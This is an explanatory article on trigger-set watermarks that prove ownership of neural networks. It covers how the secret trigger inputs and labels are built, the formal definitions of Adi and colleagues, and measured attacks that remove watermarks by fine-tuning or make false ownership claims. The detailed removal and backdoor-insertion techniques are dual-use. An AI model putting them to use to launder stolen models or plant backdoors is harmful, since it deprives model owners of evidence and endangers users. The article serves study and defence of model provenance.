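# Trigger-set watermarks for neural networks: how the secret inputs are made and why an attacker must not be able to predict them

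## What a trigger-set watermark is and whom it must withstand

A trigger-set watermark is a set of secret inputs to which a neural network's owner has trained the network to give chosen, unexpected answers. If the owner suspects that someone else's network is a copy, they test it on those inputs. A copy gives the chosen answers, while an independently trained network would not be expected to. The inputs, called triggers, and their answers form the trigger set, and the answer chosen for a trigger is its target label. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and later applied it to language models.

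Owners want such evidence because models cost a great deal to make and very little to copy. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to identify large language models, cites a reported cost of over $100 million for training GPT-4 and the 2024 leak of a model called Miqu on the sharing site Hugging Face. A thief can also copy a model without its files, by sending it many queries and training a new model on the answers. This is called model extraction, or distillation. In a joint advisory on distillation (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of taking billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models this way since at least late 2024.

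### Room for a few arbitrary exceptions

An image classifier is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in a picture as a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. To train it, engineers feed in pictures whose correct labels they know, use a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from those labels, shift the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat. They then test it on pictures they held back from training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which takes far less training than starting again because the model can already pick out edges and shapes.

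Modern networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have far more weights than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights still learned all the labels, but it scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would give. The same network, trained on the true labels with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, also fitted its training pictures perfectly, yet scored 85.75% on new ones. Its capacity to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels had not stopped it from learning the real task.

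The experiments most relevant to watermarking are those in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the labels. The networks memorised the random labels and still learned the genuine pattern from the rest, though accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the random share grew. A hundred triggers beside 50,000 ordinary pictures make up about 0.2% of the training data, which is at the harmless end of that range. Why a perfect fit does so little damage remains a puzzle, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes it up again ten years later, but an owner can use the effect without an explanation. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) notes that the task leaves many degrees of freedom in the exact values of the weights, and that a watermark can occupy some of that freedom.

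### From backdoor to proof of ownership

Security researchers first saw this slack as a danger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest firm hired to train a customer's network could return one with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered only by inputs the attacker chooses. They added altered pictures with false labels to the training data and obtained a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker was present. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1%, so it would have passed the customer's own checks. The backdoor also survived fine-tuning. After they retrained the network on Swedish traffic signs, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

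A backdoor exists only because someone trained it into the model. It is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, which exploits an error already present in an honestly trained model. To make an adversarial example, an attacker computes a change r to a picture x, as small as possible, that makes the model misclassify x + r.

An attacker wants a backdoor to be hidden, harmless to accuracy and hard to remove, and an owner wants the same of a watermark. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues made this connection explicit and built a watermark out of a backdoor. They collected 100 abstract images as triggers, assigned each a random class, such as "automobile", and trained the network on them along with its ordinary data. Each training step used 100 ordinary pictures plus two triggers, so on CIFAR-10 the network saw each trigger about ten times as often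 as each ordinary picture. The trained network gave the assigned label to all 100 triggers.

The owner can test for the watermark with the same inputs used in training, whereas a backdoor attacker needs the hidden behaviour to work on pictures the network has never seen. *T2S* (2026) also draws this distinction. A watermarked network can therefore memorise its triggers without learning any rule that links them.

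The test is attractive mainly because it needs only queries and answers. A thief who deploys a stolen model will usually offer it as an online service and keep the weights private, so the examiner can only query it. Researchers call this black-box access, and they call it white-box access when the examiner holds the weights. *EmbTracker* (2026), a watermarking scheme for jointly trained language models, uses triggers because full access to a suspect model is often unrealistic. However, the thief controls everything the examiner sees. Black-box marks tend to be less robust, according to *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025), because a thief can tamper with the outputs or try to reconstruct the triggers from the model.

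Three neighbouring techniques go by similar names:

- A mark in the weights is a message that the owner writes into the parameters themselves, and reading it takes white-box access.
- A mark in generated text, like the one in Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), uses a secret key to settle low-stakes choices between words, and it is evidence about where a passage came from, with no bearing on whether one model is a copy of another.
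- A fingerprint leaves the model untouched: the owner searches the finished model for inputs, often adversarial examples, on which it and its copies answer differently from other models, as in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026).

Researchers use different names for the same trigger-and-response mechanism. Liu, Wang and colleagues found it called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

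### The definitions of 2018

Adi and colleagues also defined what a watermark must achieve, in the style of cryptography, and later work still relies on their definitions. Let f be the ground-truth function, which gives each input x the label a person would give it. This function is undefined for abstract images. A backdoor is a pair (T, T_L), where T is the set of trigger inputs and T_L gives each one a label with T_L(x) ≠ f(x). Let M be the unmarked model and M′ the marked one. The scheme consists of three algorithms.

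- **KeyGen() → (mk, vk).** This draws a random trigger set with its labels. The marking key mk contains them and stays secret. The verification key vk contains a commitment to each trigger and each label, that is, a cryptographic value that fixes a secret in advance without revealing it. The owner publishes vk before any dispute.
- **Mark(M, mk) → M′.** This trains the triggers into the model, either into a finished one or during training from scratch.
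- **Verify(mk, vk, S) → 1 or 0.** This tests a suspect model S. It returns 1 only if every target label really is wrong, if mk matches the published commitments, and if S gives the target label on all but a small fraction ε of the triggers.

An honestly marked model must always pass, so Verify(mk, vk, M′) = 1. Beyond that, Adi and colleagues set four requirements.

A watermark must preserve the model's function, so the marked model M′ must be about as accurate as the unmarked model M on ordinary inputs x: Pr[M′(x) = f(x)] ≈ Pr[M(x) = f(x)], where f(x) is the correct label. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the unmarked network classified 93.42% of new pictures correctly, compared with 93.81% for the network trained with triggers from the start and 93.65% for the one that received them afterwards. On ImageNet, accuracy was 66.64% without the watermark and 66.51% with it. *An Information Asymmetry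 Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) measures the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. This is stricter because two equally accurate models can still err on different pictures.

*No trivial ownership* requires that nobody be able to prepare a key in advance that claims models they have never seen. In the game that defines it, the attacker first fixes a key pair (mk₁, vk₁), the owner then trains and marks a model M′, and the attacker wins if Verify(mk₁, vk₁, M′) = 1. The proof that the attacker almost never wins covers two cases. If the attacker committed to ordinary pictures with wrong labels, an accurate model gives the right labels and the claim fails. If the attacker committed to inputs outside the task, the proof assumes that the model's answers there are random, so each matches the attacker's label with probability one over the number of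 classes.

Both parts depend on the attacker's inputs being unrelated to the mistakes models actually make. This is a weak assumption, because models for the same task tend to share mistakes, and an adversarial example computed on one often fools another. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this to make successful ownership claims on models that nobody had stolen, including the one behind Amazon's image-recognition service.

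*Unremovability.* The attacker receives M′, vk and access to correct labels, and returns a model M″. The attacker wins if M″ is about as accurate as the original and Verify(mk, vk, M″) = 0. Anyone with enough data and time can win by training a fresh model, so the definition only covers attackers who use much less effort than that. The proof assumes that the backdoor is persistent, meaning that any procedure that can remove it could also turn an arbitrary bad network into an accurate one in the same time.

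Adi and colleagues could support that claim only by experiment, because it concerns how real networks behave. They fine-tuned marked models with as much data and as many passes over it as the original training had used, and the triggers they had trained in from the start largely survived. When they adapted a CIFAR-10 model to a different image collection, STL-10, it still gave the target label on 72 of the 100 triggers. However, moving to new classes means replacing the network's output layer, and they put the old layer back to test the triggers, which a judge who can only query a thief's service cannot do.

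Extraction is a different problem because the thief trains a new model only on answers to their own queries, which are unlikely to include a secret abstract image.

*Unforgeability.* An attacker who knows the public vk but not mk should be unable to pass Verify under that vk with any model. Otherwise a thief could claim the owner's published commitment as his own. The commitments alone guarantee this requirement, as long as they remain secure. It does not protect the watermark after a trial, because running Verify exposes mk, and anyone who learns the triggers can retrain the model until it drops them. The basic scheme therefore needs an examiner who will keep mk secret.

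### The parties, and a running example

The discussion below involves five parties. The *owner* trains and marks the model. The *thief* holds or serves an unauthorised copy and wants to hide where it came from. The *judge* is the trusted party that runs Verify and decides. The judge needs only query access to the suspect model, and whoever serves the model need not know about the test. The *claimant* is whoever presents a trigger set as proof, and may be lying. The *innocent developer* trained a model for the same task independently of the owner's, and could lose it if a dishonest claimant succeeds.

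Most designers have worried about someone stealing the model. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues argued that a scheme is useless for settling legal ownership disputes if it cannot withstand a malicious claimant, however well its marks survive. *FIT-Print* (2025), a paper on fingerprints, describes how a malicious developer could register fraudulent test samples with the verifier, then use them to claim a model that someone else trained independently.

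The running example is a classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes. Its owner generates 100 abstract images as triggers, assigns each a target label drawn at random from the ten classes, and trains the model to give those labels. The match rate is the share of triggers on which a model gives the target label. An unmodified copy of the owner's model has a match rate of 100%.

An independent model scores about 10%, or 10 triggers out of 100, because the owner chose the labels at random. The model's own outputs needn't be random. If it labels every abstract image "frog", it still matches about ten triggers, because about ten of the owner's labels will be "frog". In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the unmarked network matched 7. The standards body MPAI illustrates the difference between unmarked and marked networks with a single trigger whose target label is "truck". The unmarked network classifies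 it as "frog" with 10% confidence, and the marked one classifies it as "truck" with 97%.

A judge has to set a decision threshold between 10 and 100, the match rate above which the suspect model counts as a copy. A thief may have lowered the match rate to 72 or less by fine-tuning the model. The basic method has changed little since 2018. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) applies it to classifiers that represent data as very long vectors, and still uses synthetic images from outside the task, random labels and a commitment before release.

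All of this supposes that the triggers are unpredictable, a word that covers four separate demands:

- A thief cannot guess the trigger inputs.
- A thief cannot recover them from the model's weights.
- A thief cannot recognise them when they arrive as queries.
- A claimant cannot choose them to suit the claim.

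## How trigger inputs and their labels are made

How well a trigger set meets these four demands depends largely on how its owner makes it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) reduces eleven published schemes to one procedure and finds that they differ mainly in how the owner makes the inputs and picks the labels.

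Researchers devised almost all of the methods below between 2017 and 2022. Lee and colleagues compared eleven schemes, which cover every kind of input described here except patterns found by evolutionary search. The method of Adi and colleagues is still used, for instance in the 2026 scheme for hyperdimensional classifiers.

An input is in-distribution if it resembles what the model handles in ordinary use. For the ten-class classifier in the running example, a photograph of a ship is in-distribution and an abstract painting is out-of-distribution. A memorised trigger is one the network has learned as a single case, with no rule linking it to the other triggers. A pattern trigger is an ordinary input with a mark added. Every trigger in the set carries the same mark, so the network can learn one rule for all of them.

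Guo and Potkonjak (2019), in *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking*, sorted existing methods in much the same way and found drawbacks in both kinds. A fixed set of special pictures has no natural connection to its owner, which is why Adi and colleagues needed commitments, and its limited size weakens the proof of ownership. A pattern can be the owner's logo, added to as many pictures as they like. But a prominent pattern may also change the answers of unmarked networks, and an inconspicuous one may disappear when a thief fine-tunes the model.

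### Pictures from outside the task

The simplest procedure starts with pictures unrelated to the task. The standard example is the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, which can be made without a trained model or any calculation. Adi and colleagues drew both images and labels at random so that the pictures would be uncorrelated, and an owner who revealed some of them would give away nothing about the others. Their method for proving ownership in public depends on this, because the owner has to reveal part of the set to show that its labels are wrong.

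Jialong Zhang and colleagues also used pictures from another task in 2018, but gave them all the same label. Namba and Sakuma (2019), in *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting*, rebuilt this method to compare it with others. They labelled 6,742 pictures of the handwritten digit 1 as "airplane" for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and 2,400 pictures of the letter m as "0" for a classifier of handwritten digits.

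*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) groups this method with that of Adi and colleagues, and the two kinds of picture are alike as inputs. But the network learns something different from each. It has to memorize a hundred unrelated paintings with random labels one by one, whereas for thousands of pictures of the same digit with the same label it can learn a single rule, for instance that a thin upright stroke on a plain background means "airplane".

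Random noise is also out-of-distribution. In *DeepSigns* (2018), Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar selected noise images by the activations they produce, which are the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for each input. Pictures of the same class produce similar activations, so the training pictures form clusters in the space of possible activations. Hardly any training pictures fall in the regions between these clusters.

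The owner first trains the network and maps the clusters that the training pictures' activations form. They then generate a random image, run it through the network, and count the training pictures whose activations lie within a small distance ε of the new image's. If the count is below a threshold, the image becomes a candidate; otherwise, the owner discards it and draws another. The owner assigns each candidate a random class.

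Rouhani and colleagues start with twenty times as many candidate triggers as they need. They fine-tune the network on these candidates and some of the original training data. They then keep only the candidates that get the target label from the marked network but not from the unmarked one, and choose the final triggers from these at random.

This filter ensures that the owner's own unmarked network scores zero, but an innocent developer's network can still match a few random labels by chance. Rouhani and colleagues judged the risk of false matches small because the unused regions differ between models, whereas models for the same task tend to separate the classes in similar places.

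### Ordinary pictures with a mark added

A pattern trigger starts from an ordinary picture x and a mark t. In the notation of *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, the trigger is

x_w = (1 − α)x + αt,

where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets the opacity of the mark. A variant gives every pixel its own opacity through a mask Γ, so that x_w = (1 − Γ) ⊙ x + Γ ⊙ t, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mark can then cover one corner and leave the rest of the picture alone.

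Jialong Zhang and colleagues made trigger inputs by adding visible marks to pictures. In Namba and Sakuma's version of this method, every picture with the word "test" across it, such as a picture of a ship, gets the label "airplane". Another variant adds random noise instead of the word. To make these inputs, the owner needs only some training pictures and a mark.

A network trained on pictures marked with a logo learns to respond to the logo itself. In *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, Li and Zhang (2019) put the logo "TEST" on new pictures and sent them to a watermarked network, which gave the target label more than 91% of the time. The owner can therefore make new triggers for every dispute, but so can anyone who sees a trigger and copies its logo.

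The owner also has to supply many examples before the network learns to give one label to a whole kind of picture. Namba and Sakuma used thousands of triggers for some methods of this type, but only 30 for methods that rely on the network overfitting to particular pictures. Their network became less accurate when they trained it on more of these memorised triggers, although Adi and colleagues saw no such drop with 100.

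The mark can also be invisible. Li and colleagues describe a 2018 method in which Guo and Potkonjak sign a picture by computing

x′ = x + αm,

where m is a string of pseudorandom bits (bits that look random but come from a fixed calculation) spread over random pixel positions. A binary search finds a strength α at which people cannot see the signature and the network can still detect it. The owner trains the network on unsigned pictures first, then fine-tunes it to give signed ones their target labels. To an unmarked network, a signed ship is still a ship. Unmarked networks gave the target label on at most 0.1% of signed pictures.

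Such a signature can carry a message. In the version Guo and Potkonjak used for CIFAR-10 in 2019, 64 altered pixels hold 128 bits, which someone who knows the code can read from left to right and top to bottom. But the faintness of the original signature turned out to be a weakness. When Guo and Potkonjak fine-tuned a marked network on 1,000 held-out pictures, its match rate fell by 74 percentage points.

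### Searching for the best place to put the mark

A bolder signature survives fine-tuning better, but it may also change the answers of unmarked networks and so produce false matches. In 2019 Guo and Potkonjak kept the signature bold and searched for the positions where it disturbs an unmarked network least. They used differential evolution, a method of guided trial and error that needs no gradients. Small changes to a picture are usually computed from the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss, but a gradient is specific to one picture and the signature has to work on all of them.

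The search begins with a population of random candidates, each a list of pixel positions for the mark. To challenge one candidate, the algorithm picks three others, P₀, P₁ and P₂, and combines them into a new one:

P = P₀ + F × (P₁ − P₂),

where F is a weight. It adds each rival pattern to the same 640 training pictures and counts how many an unmarked network still classifies correctly. The pattern with the higher count stays in the population. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the best candidate.

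The pixels in a candidate have no natural order, so the algorithm has to choose how to pair them with those in the other candidate for the subtraction. When it paired them at random, the pixels drifted and the score stalled at around 0.89, but the search converged once it paired each pixel with the nearest one.

The pixels moved towards the edges of the image, away from the object in the middle. For a logo, the search could adjust only position and opacity. It settled on an opacity of about 0.4 and, to Guo and Potkonjak's surprise, a position that was not in a corner. They then trained five new unmarked networks of a design that the search had not used, and these gave the target label on 1.15% of triggers. Across the designs they tested, the false-match rate was up to ten times lower than with the same pixel values in random positions. The match rate of a marked network fell by only 0.29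 percentage points after fine-tuning.

Guo and Potkonjak built all their triggers from test pictures that the network had never trained on, and the marked network still gave the target label on 93.67% of the triggers. Because it could not have memorised these pictures, it must have learned a rule about the mark.

### Pictures beside the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one or more for each class, and its decision boundary is the surface where the answer changes. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, put their triggers right beside it. They start from a trained model and some ordinary labelled pictures, and shift each picture by the fast gradient sign method:

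x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss of a network with weights θ on picture x with correct label y, and ∇ₓJ is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Each pixel's value changes by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Some shifted pictures cross the boundary, and the network misclassifies them. Le Merrer and colleagues call these true adversaries, and use "false adversaries" for shifted pictures that the network still classifies correctly. In one example with handwritten digits, a 2 classified as a 9 was a true adversary, and a 9 still classified as a 9 was a false one. An owner who wants 100 triggers collects 50 of each and fine-tunes the network until it classifies all 100 correctly. This moves the boundary out around the true adversaries, while the false ones limit how far it shifts elsewhere.

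This reverses the usual arrangement because the target labels are correct. The owner identifies the marked network by its correct answers on inputs that other networks misclassify. The scheme therefore works only if adversarial examples computed on one network also fool others, and Adi and colleagues objected that it is unclear when they do. Chance matches are also more common. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unmarked network has an even chance of matching each trigger's label, so it would match about 50 out of 100 instead of about 10. Such a set would also fail Adi and colleagues' Verify algorithm, which rejects any set whose labels are not all wrong.

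Namba and Sakuma raised an objection that looks more serious. Fine-tuning a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples is adversarial training, which developers use to make networks more robust and more accurate, so a developer who copied nothing could pass the ownership test. In their experiments, frontier stitching was the only method that did not perfectly separate the marked network from the unmarked one even before any attack.

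The owner can also use unaltered pictures that already lie near the boundary. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* describes a 2022 method that picks pictures for which the network gives several classes nearly equal probabilities. A slight change to the weights is enough to change the labels the network gives these pictures, so the owner can embed them with little effect on the rest of the model.

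### Triggers that look like ordinary data

Most schemes use trigger images that are deliberately unlike the training data, as Lee and colleagues describe, but Namba and Sakuma's scheme does not. They picked 30 images at random from the training set, left the pixels unchanged, and gave each image a random wrong label. For example, one photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", while the network must still label all other dogs "dog". Because the trigger images are unaltered, nothing in them distinguishes them from ordinary queries.

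An accurate independent model will output "dog", so it should match almost none of these triggers. The secret is only which pictures the owner chose and which labels they got, so the owner is safer keeping the training data private as well. In preliminary tests, Namba and Sakuma found that retraining the network or pruning it (deleting its smallest weights) immediately removed these triggers, so they had to devise a different way of training them in.

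Li and Zhang wanted pictures that look ordinary but also tie the model to its owner's logo. They train a small network, the encoder, which takes an ordinary picture and the logo and outputs a trigger. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell triggers from ordinary pictures. The encoder's loss has four parts, and it grows when:

- the trigger's pixel values differ from the original's;
- its visual structure differs, according to a standard index of image similarity;
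- the discriminator recognises it as a trigger;
- the classifier does not give it the target label.

Li and Zhang train the encoder and the discriminator in turn, and the classifier alongside them. They make triggers from 1% of the training pictures (500 for CIFAR-10) and assign each a random target label. They keep some difference between each trigger and its original picture, since the classifier would have nothing to detect in a perfect copy. A smaller difference hides the trigger better but is harder for the classifier to learn.

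The hidden change depends on the content of each picture, so a thief cannot subtract it from one picture and add it to another, as they could with a visible logo. Li and Zhang also tested what would happen if an attacker copied the entire set-up except the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. They trained five times with the same data, network designs and settings, changing only the seed. Triggers from one run mostly failed on the other four models, but in one case the match rate reached 68%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The seed therefore gives some protection, but less reliably than a cryptographic key would.

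The pictures share a logo, but their labels are unrelated to it. The hidden change can at most indicate that a picture is a trigger, so the classifier still has to memorize each picture's label.

### Choosing the labels

The easiest choice is to give every trigger the same wrong label, as Jialong Zhang and colleagues did with "airplane". This works well when the triggers carry a visible logo, because an unmarked network still classifies each image by the object in it. It labels a ship with "TEST" written across it as a ship, so its answers match almost none of the trigger labels.

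Pictures from outside the task have no correct label among the task's classes. If the owner's triggers are handwritten 1s labeled "airplane", an innocent developer's classifier that happens to label every handwritten 1 "airplane" would match the whole trigger set. Giving each picture a random label guards against this. Namba and Sakuma saw no such accidental match, but they compared each marked network with a model trained only on ordinary data, which gives little evidence of how often it might happen across many developers.

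With random labels, chance matches also become rarer as the number of classes grows. The unmarked CIFAR-10 network of Adi and colleagues matched 7 of 100 triggers, but their CIFAR-100 network, with 100 classes, matched 1, and their ImageNet network, with about 1,000, matched none. Li and colleagues, in their survey, describe these labels as random draws that leave out the class an unmarked network would predict. Adi and colleagues say only that they gave each image a random class, and 7 matches out of 100 is about what random draws with no class left out would produce. Leaving out the predicted class would lower the match rate for the unmarked network that made the prediction and for any network that resembles it.

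An owner can instead compute each label from a secret key. DAWN, a system that sits in front of a model, does this by shuffling the model's true answers to a few selected queries.

*Deep Intellectual Property Protection* also lists a 2020 method that assigns the triggers to a new class. The ten-class classifier in the running example would gain an eleventh output. An unmarked ten-class network cannot output the eleventh class, so it cannot match the trigger labels by chance. But the extra class is easy to notice for anyone who has the model, and a thief can suppress it without harming the service.

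In an untargeted backdoor watermark, which the same survey dates to 2022, the owner adds the same pattern to every trigger, as with a logo, but gives each trigger a random label. Because the pattern appears with every class, it doesn't help the network predict any particular one, and the network learns to give erratic answers when the pattern is present.

Scattering the answers is meant to make the watermark less dangerous. A pattern with a fixed target class is a working backdoor, and anyone who discovers it can make the model label any picture as that class, such as "airplane". If the answers are scattered, they can still make the model give wrong answers, but they can't choose which ones. This makes checking the watermark harder for the judge, who has no target label to look for on fresh pictures and has to compare the model's answers with and without the pattern. The owner can also put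 such triggers into a published dataset, to check later whether someone trained a model on it.

### Rules, exceptions and what survives

If the triggers share both a feature and a label, the network can learn a rule that connects them. If they share neither, it has to memorize each trigger as an exception.

Researchers disagree about which triggers make a watermark last longer. Li and colleagues argued for triggers that belong to the task, because the network then uses the same features for them as for its real work, which makes the two harder for a thief to separate. A network may learn out-of-distribution triggers through separate features, which fine-tuning could remove more easily. Guo and Potkonjak argued that their pattern lasts because it looks so unlike ordinary pictures that recognising it is largely independent of recognising objects, so further training on ordinary data does not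 weaken it.

The experiments so far tend to support Guo and Potkonjak. Their bold pattern survived fine-tuning almost intact, while the faint signature lost most of its matches. The watermark made from relabelled training pictures, the most in-distribution triggers, disappeared as soon as Namba and Sakuma retrained the network. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the bold and faint patterns differ in strength as well as in their likeness to ordinary data, and training methods that deliberately entangle triggers with ordinary pictures may change the result.

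The table compares the families of trigger on four questions.

| Family | Memorised or pattern? | In or out of distribution? | Does making it need a trained model? | Where does the secret lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels (Adi and colleagues) | Memorised | Out | No | The choice of images and their labels |
| Unrelated pictures, one label (Jialong Zhang and colleagues) | One rule for the whole kind, without an added mark | Out | No | The kind of picture and its class |
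| Visible logo, text or noise (Jialong Zhang and colleagues) | Pattern | Ordinary picture, unusual mark | No | The mark and its class |
| Faint signature (Li and colleagues, on Guo and Potkonjak's 2018 method) | Pattern | Close to in | Only to tune its strength | The bits and their pixel positions |
| Pattern placed by evolutionary search (Guo and Potkonjak) | Pattern | Ordinary picture, unusual mark | Yes, an unmarked one | The pattern's pixel values and positions |
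| Frontier stitching (Le Merrer and colleagues) | Memorised | Close to in | Yes | Which pictures the owner shifted |
| Relabelled training pictures (Namba and Sakuma) | Memorised | In | No | Which pictures, and their wrong labels |
| Pictures altered by an encoder (Li and Zhang) | Mostly memorised | Close to in | No, but the encoder trains alongside the classifier | The encoder's weights and seed, and the labels |
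| Noise in rarely used activations (*DeepSigns*) | Memorised | Out | Yes | The noise images and their labels |

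## Why triggers must be unpredictable and where the randomness comes from

Each kind of trigger relies on a secret, such as a logo, a random seed or a choice of pictures. How well the secret is protected depends on what an attacker already knows. It is safest to assume that the attacker knows the whole method, including the kind of picture and the rule for choosing labels, and lacks only the owner's random choices. Adi and colleagues define the attacker as knowing the marking algorithm, and Lee and colleagues point out that insiders can leak an algorithm. An owner can also draw new random numbers for every model, which is much easier than inventing a new method.

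Suppose a thief has the ten-class classifier of the running example, including its weights, and wants to remove the watermark carried by its 100 triggers. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures can weaken the watermark only as a side effect, because none of those pictures resembles a trigger and the loss function does not penalise the network for keeping its answers on the triggers. If the thief can make inputs that the network treats like the triggers, fine-tuning on them with other labels works much better. This directly trains the network to change its answers on the triggers, and accuracy on ordinary pictures barely suffers because the triggers are not part of the task. The match rate falls to about that of an independent model, so the owner can no longer use it as evidence.

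The thief can remove the watermark without the owner's own triggers. If the owner writes "TEST" across 100 secret pictures, the thief can write "TEST" across 100 others, and retraining the model on those will change its answers on the owner's pictures too. So the owner's pictures must be impossible to identify, and the model's answers to them must also survive retraining on anything else the thief can make.

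### What Adi and colleagues proved and what they assumed

Adi and colleagues turn this into two conditions on the algorithm that draws trigger sets. They call a backdoor strong if it meets both, and they want it to be hard to remove even for someone who can run the algorithm any number of times.

- **Non-overlap.** Every trigger set has at least n members, where n is a number that sets the level of security. For two independently drawn sets T and T′, Pr[T ∩ T′ ≠ ∅] is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n.
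- **Persistency.** As noted earlier, a procedure that removes the backdoor in time t could also make any bad network accurate in the same time. Removing the backdoor without the trigger set therefore costs as much as training afresh, and the thief has gained nothing by stealing the model.

An owner can ensure non-overlap by drawing from a large enough collection, but non-overlap concerns only the pictures themselves. If two owners write "TEST" on random pictures from a huge collection, their sets will almost certainly not overlap, but retraining on one set still destroys the watermark made with the other. Only persistency can protect the watermark against a thief who makes his own triggers.

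Their theorem states that if a strong backdoor and a secure commitment scheme exist, then the three algorithms KeyGen, Mark and Verify form a watermark that meets their requirements. To prove that a thief cannot remove the watermark, Adi and colleagues consider a thief who has the marked model and the published key, which contains commitments to the triggers. They replace these commitments one at a time with commitments to triggers from an unrelated set, until the published key has nothing to do with the real triggers. Because commitments hide their contents, the thief cannot notice the replacements, and his chance of success stays almost the same. A thief who can remove the watermark with the published key can therefore remove it without the key. By persistency, his procedure would then also turn any bad network into an accurate one in the same short time, which Adi and colleagues assume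 no procedure can do.

This proves that publishing the commitments doesn't help the thief, but not that trained networks have persistent backdoors. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* objects that the claim of persistence is "not supported with proofs", and reports removing watermarks made from logos, noise and abstract images. The attack uses only public data and doesn't need the triggers or the owner's training data.

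Strictly, the attack does not contradict persistency as Adi and colleagues define it, because their definition limits only the thief's time and the attack takes about as long as training a network. It does contradict a variant they mention, in which the thief has unlimited time but little access to correct labels. The distinction may not matter much to an owner, since avoiding the work of collecting labelled data is a large part of what a thief hopes to gain. The same paper cites a survey in which data scientists spent around 80% of their time preparing and managing data.

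### A thief who knows the generator

Lee and colleagues tested how much a thief gains by knowing the watermarking method. They marked 55 models, one for each pairing of eleven schemes with five picture collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The thief had the stolen model and half of the test pictures, none of which the owner had used for training.

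They then compared two thieves. The first knows that the model carries a watermark but not which kind. He fine-tunes the model on his ordinary pictures and on pictures from another collection that he labels with the stolen model's answers. This alone pushed the match rate below 80% in 36 of the 55 models, and below 10% in 19 of them.

The other thief also knows how the scheme generates its inputs, but lacks the source images, the triggers, their labels and the training data. He trains an autoencoder, a network that redraws a picture, to make pictures that look like the scheme's triggers and that the stolen model assigns to a chosen class. He trains one autoencoder per class because he does not know which classes the owner chose. This took Lee and colleagues between 3 and 12 minutes per autoencoder. He then gives each picture a random different label and adds it to the fine-tuning data.

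The table gives match rates for five kinds of trigger after each attack. All of these models began at 100%.

| Triggers | CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, method-aware | Traffic signs, ordinary fine-tuning | Traffic signs, method-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise pattern, one label | 99.14% | 3.78% | 84.46% | 5.63% |
| Unrelated pictures, one label | 99.10% | 17.26% | 100% | 99.77% |
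| Visible logo or text | 24.54% | 26.92% | 0.36% | 53.96% |
| Abstract images, random labels | 60% | 54% | 51% | 83% |
| Pictures beside the decision boundary | 24% | 12% | 79% | 8% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker's knowledge of the method lowered accuracy on the owner's triggers by about 95 percentage points for noise patterns and 82 for unrelated pictures, but only 6 for abstract images. The natural explanation is that a network learns one rule for the noise patterns, which an attacker can unteach with his own examples. It would learn each randomly labeled abstract image as a separate exception, so retraining on other abstract images would do little to it. An experiment by Adi and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a second set of 100 new images into models that already carried a watermark, as a rival claimant might. The original set survived, even after further fine-tuning, while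 the new set largely faded.

The other figures only partly support the conclusion that a thief can find a learned rule but not separate random cases.

Lee and colleagues traced the thief's failure against the unrelated pictures on traffic signs to the extra pictures he had added to protect accuracy, not to difficulty in finding a learned rule. When they left those extra pictures out, the match rate fell to 0% with no loss of accuracy. With the logos, the better-informed thief did worse than the ignorant one because the autoencoder could imitate noise well but not written content. The logo did not survive ordinary fine-tuning on traffic signs anyway.

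The pictures near the decision boundary are more of a problem for the conclusion. Le Merrer and colleagues make them one by one, with no shared mark, but the method-aware attack cut their match rate from 79% to 8% on traffic signs and from 66% to 6% on TinyImageNet. Anyone who holds a model can compute pictures near its boundary, so the thief can make triggers much like the owner's. Making the triggers separately did not protect them, probably because the method uses so little randomness, whereas the abstract images had randomness in both the pictures and the labels.

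Even that randomness gives limited protection. Ordinary fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of the method, had already removed 40 of the abstract images' 100 matches on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, the abstract images kept more matches against an attacker who knew the method than against one who didn't, probably again because of the autoencoder. Since abstract images differ from noise patterns in appearance as well as labels, the comparison can't show how much of their advantage comes from the random labels.

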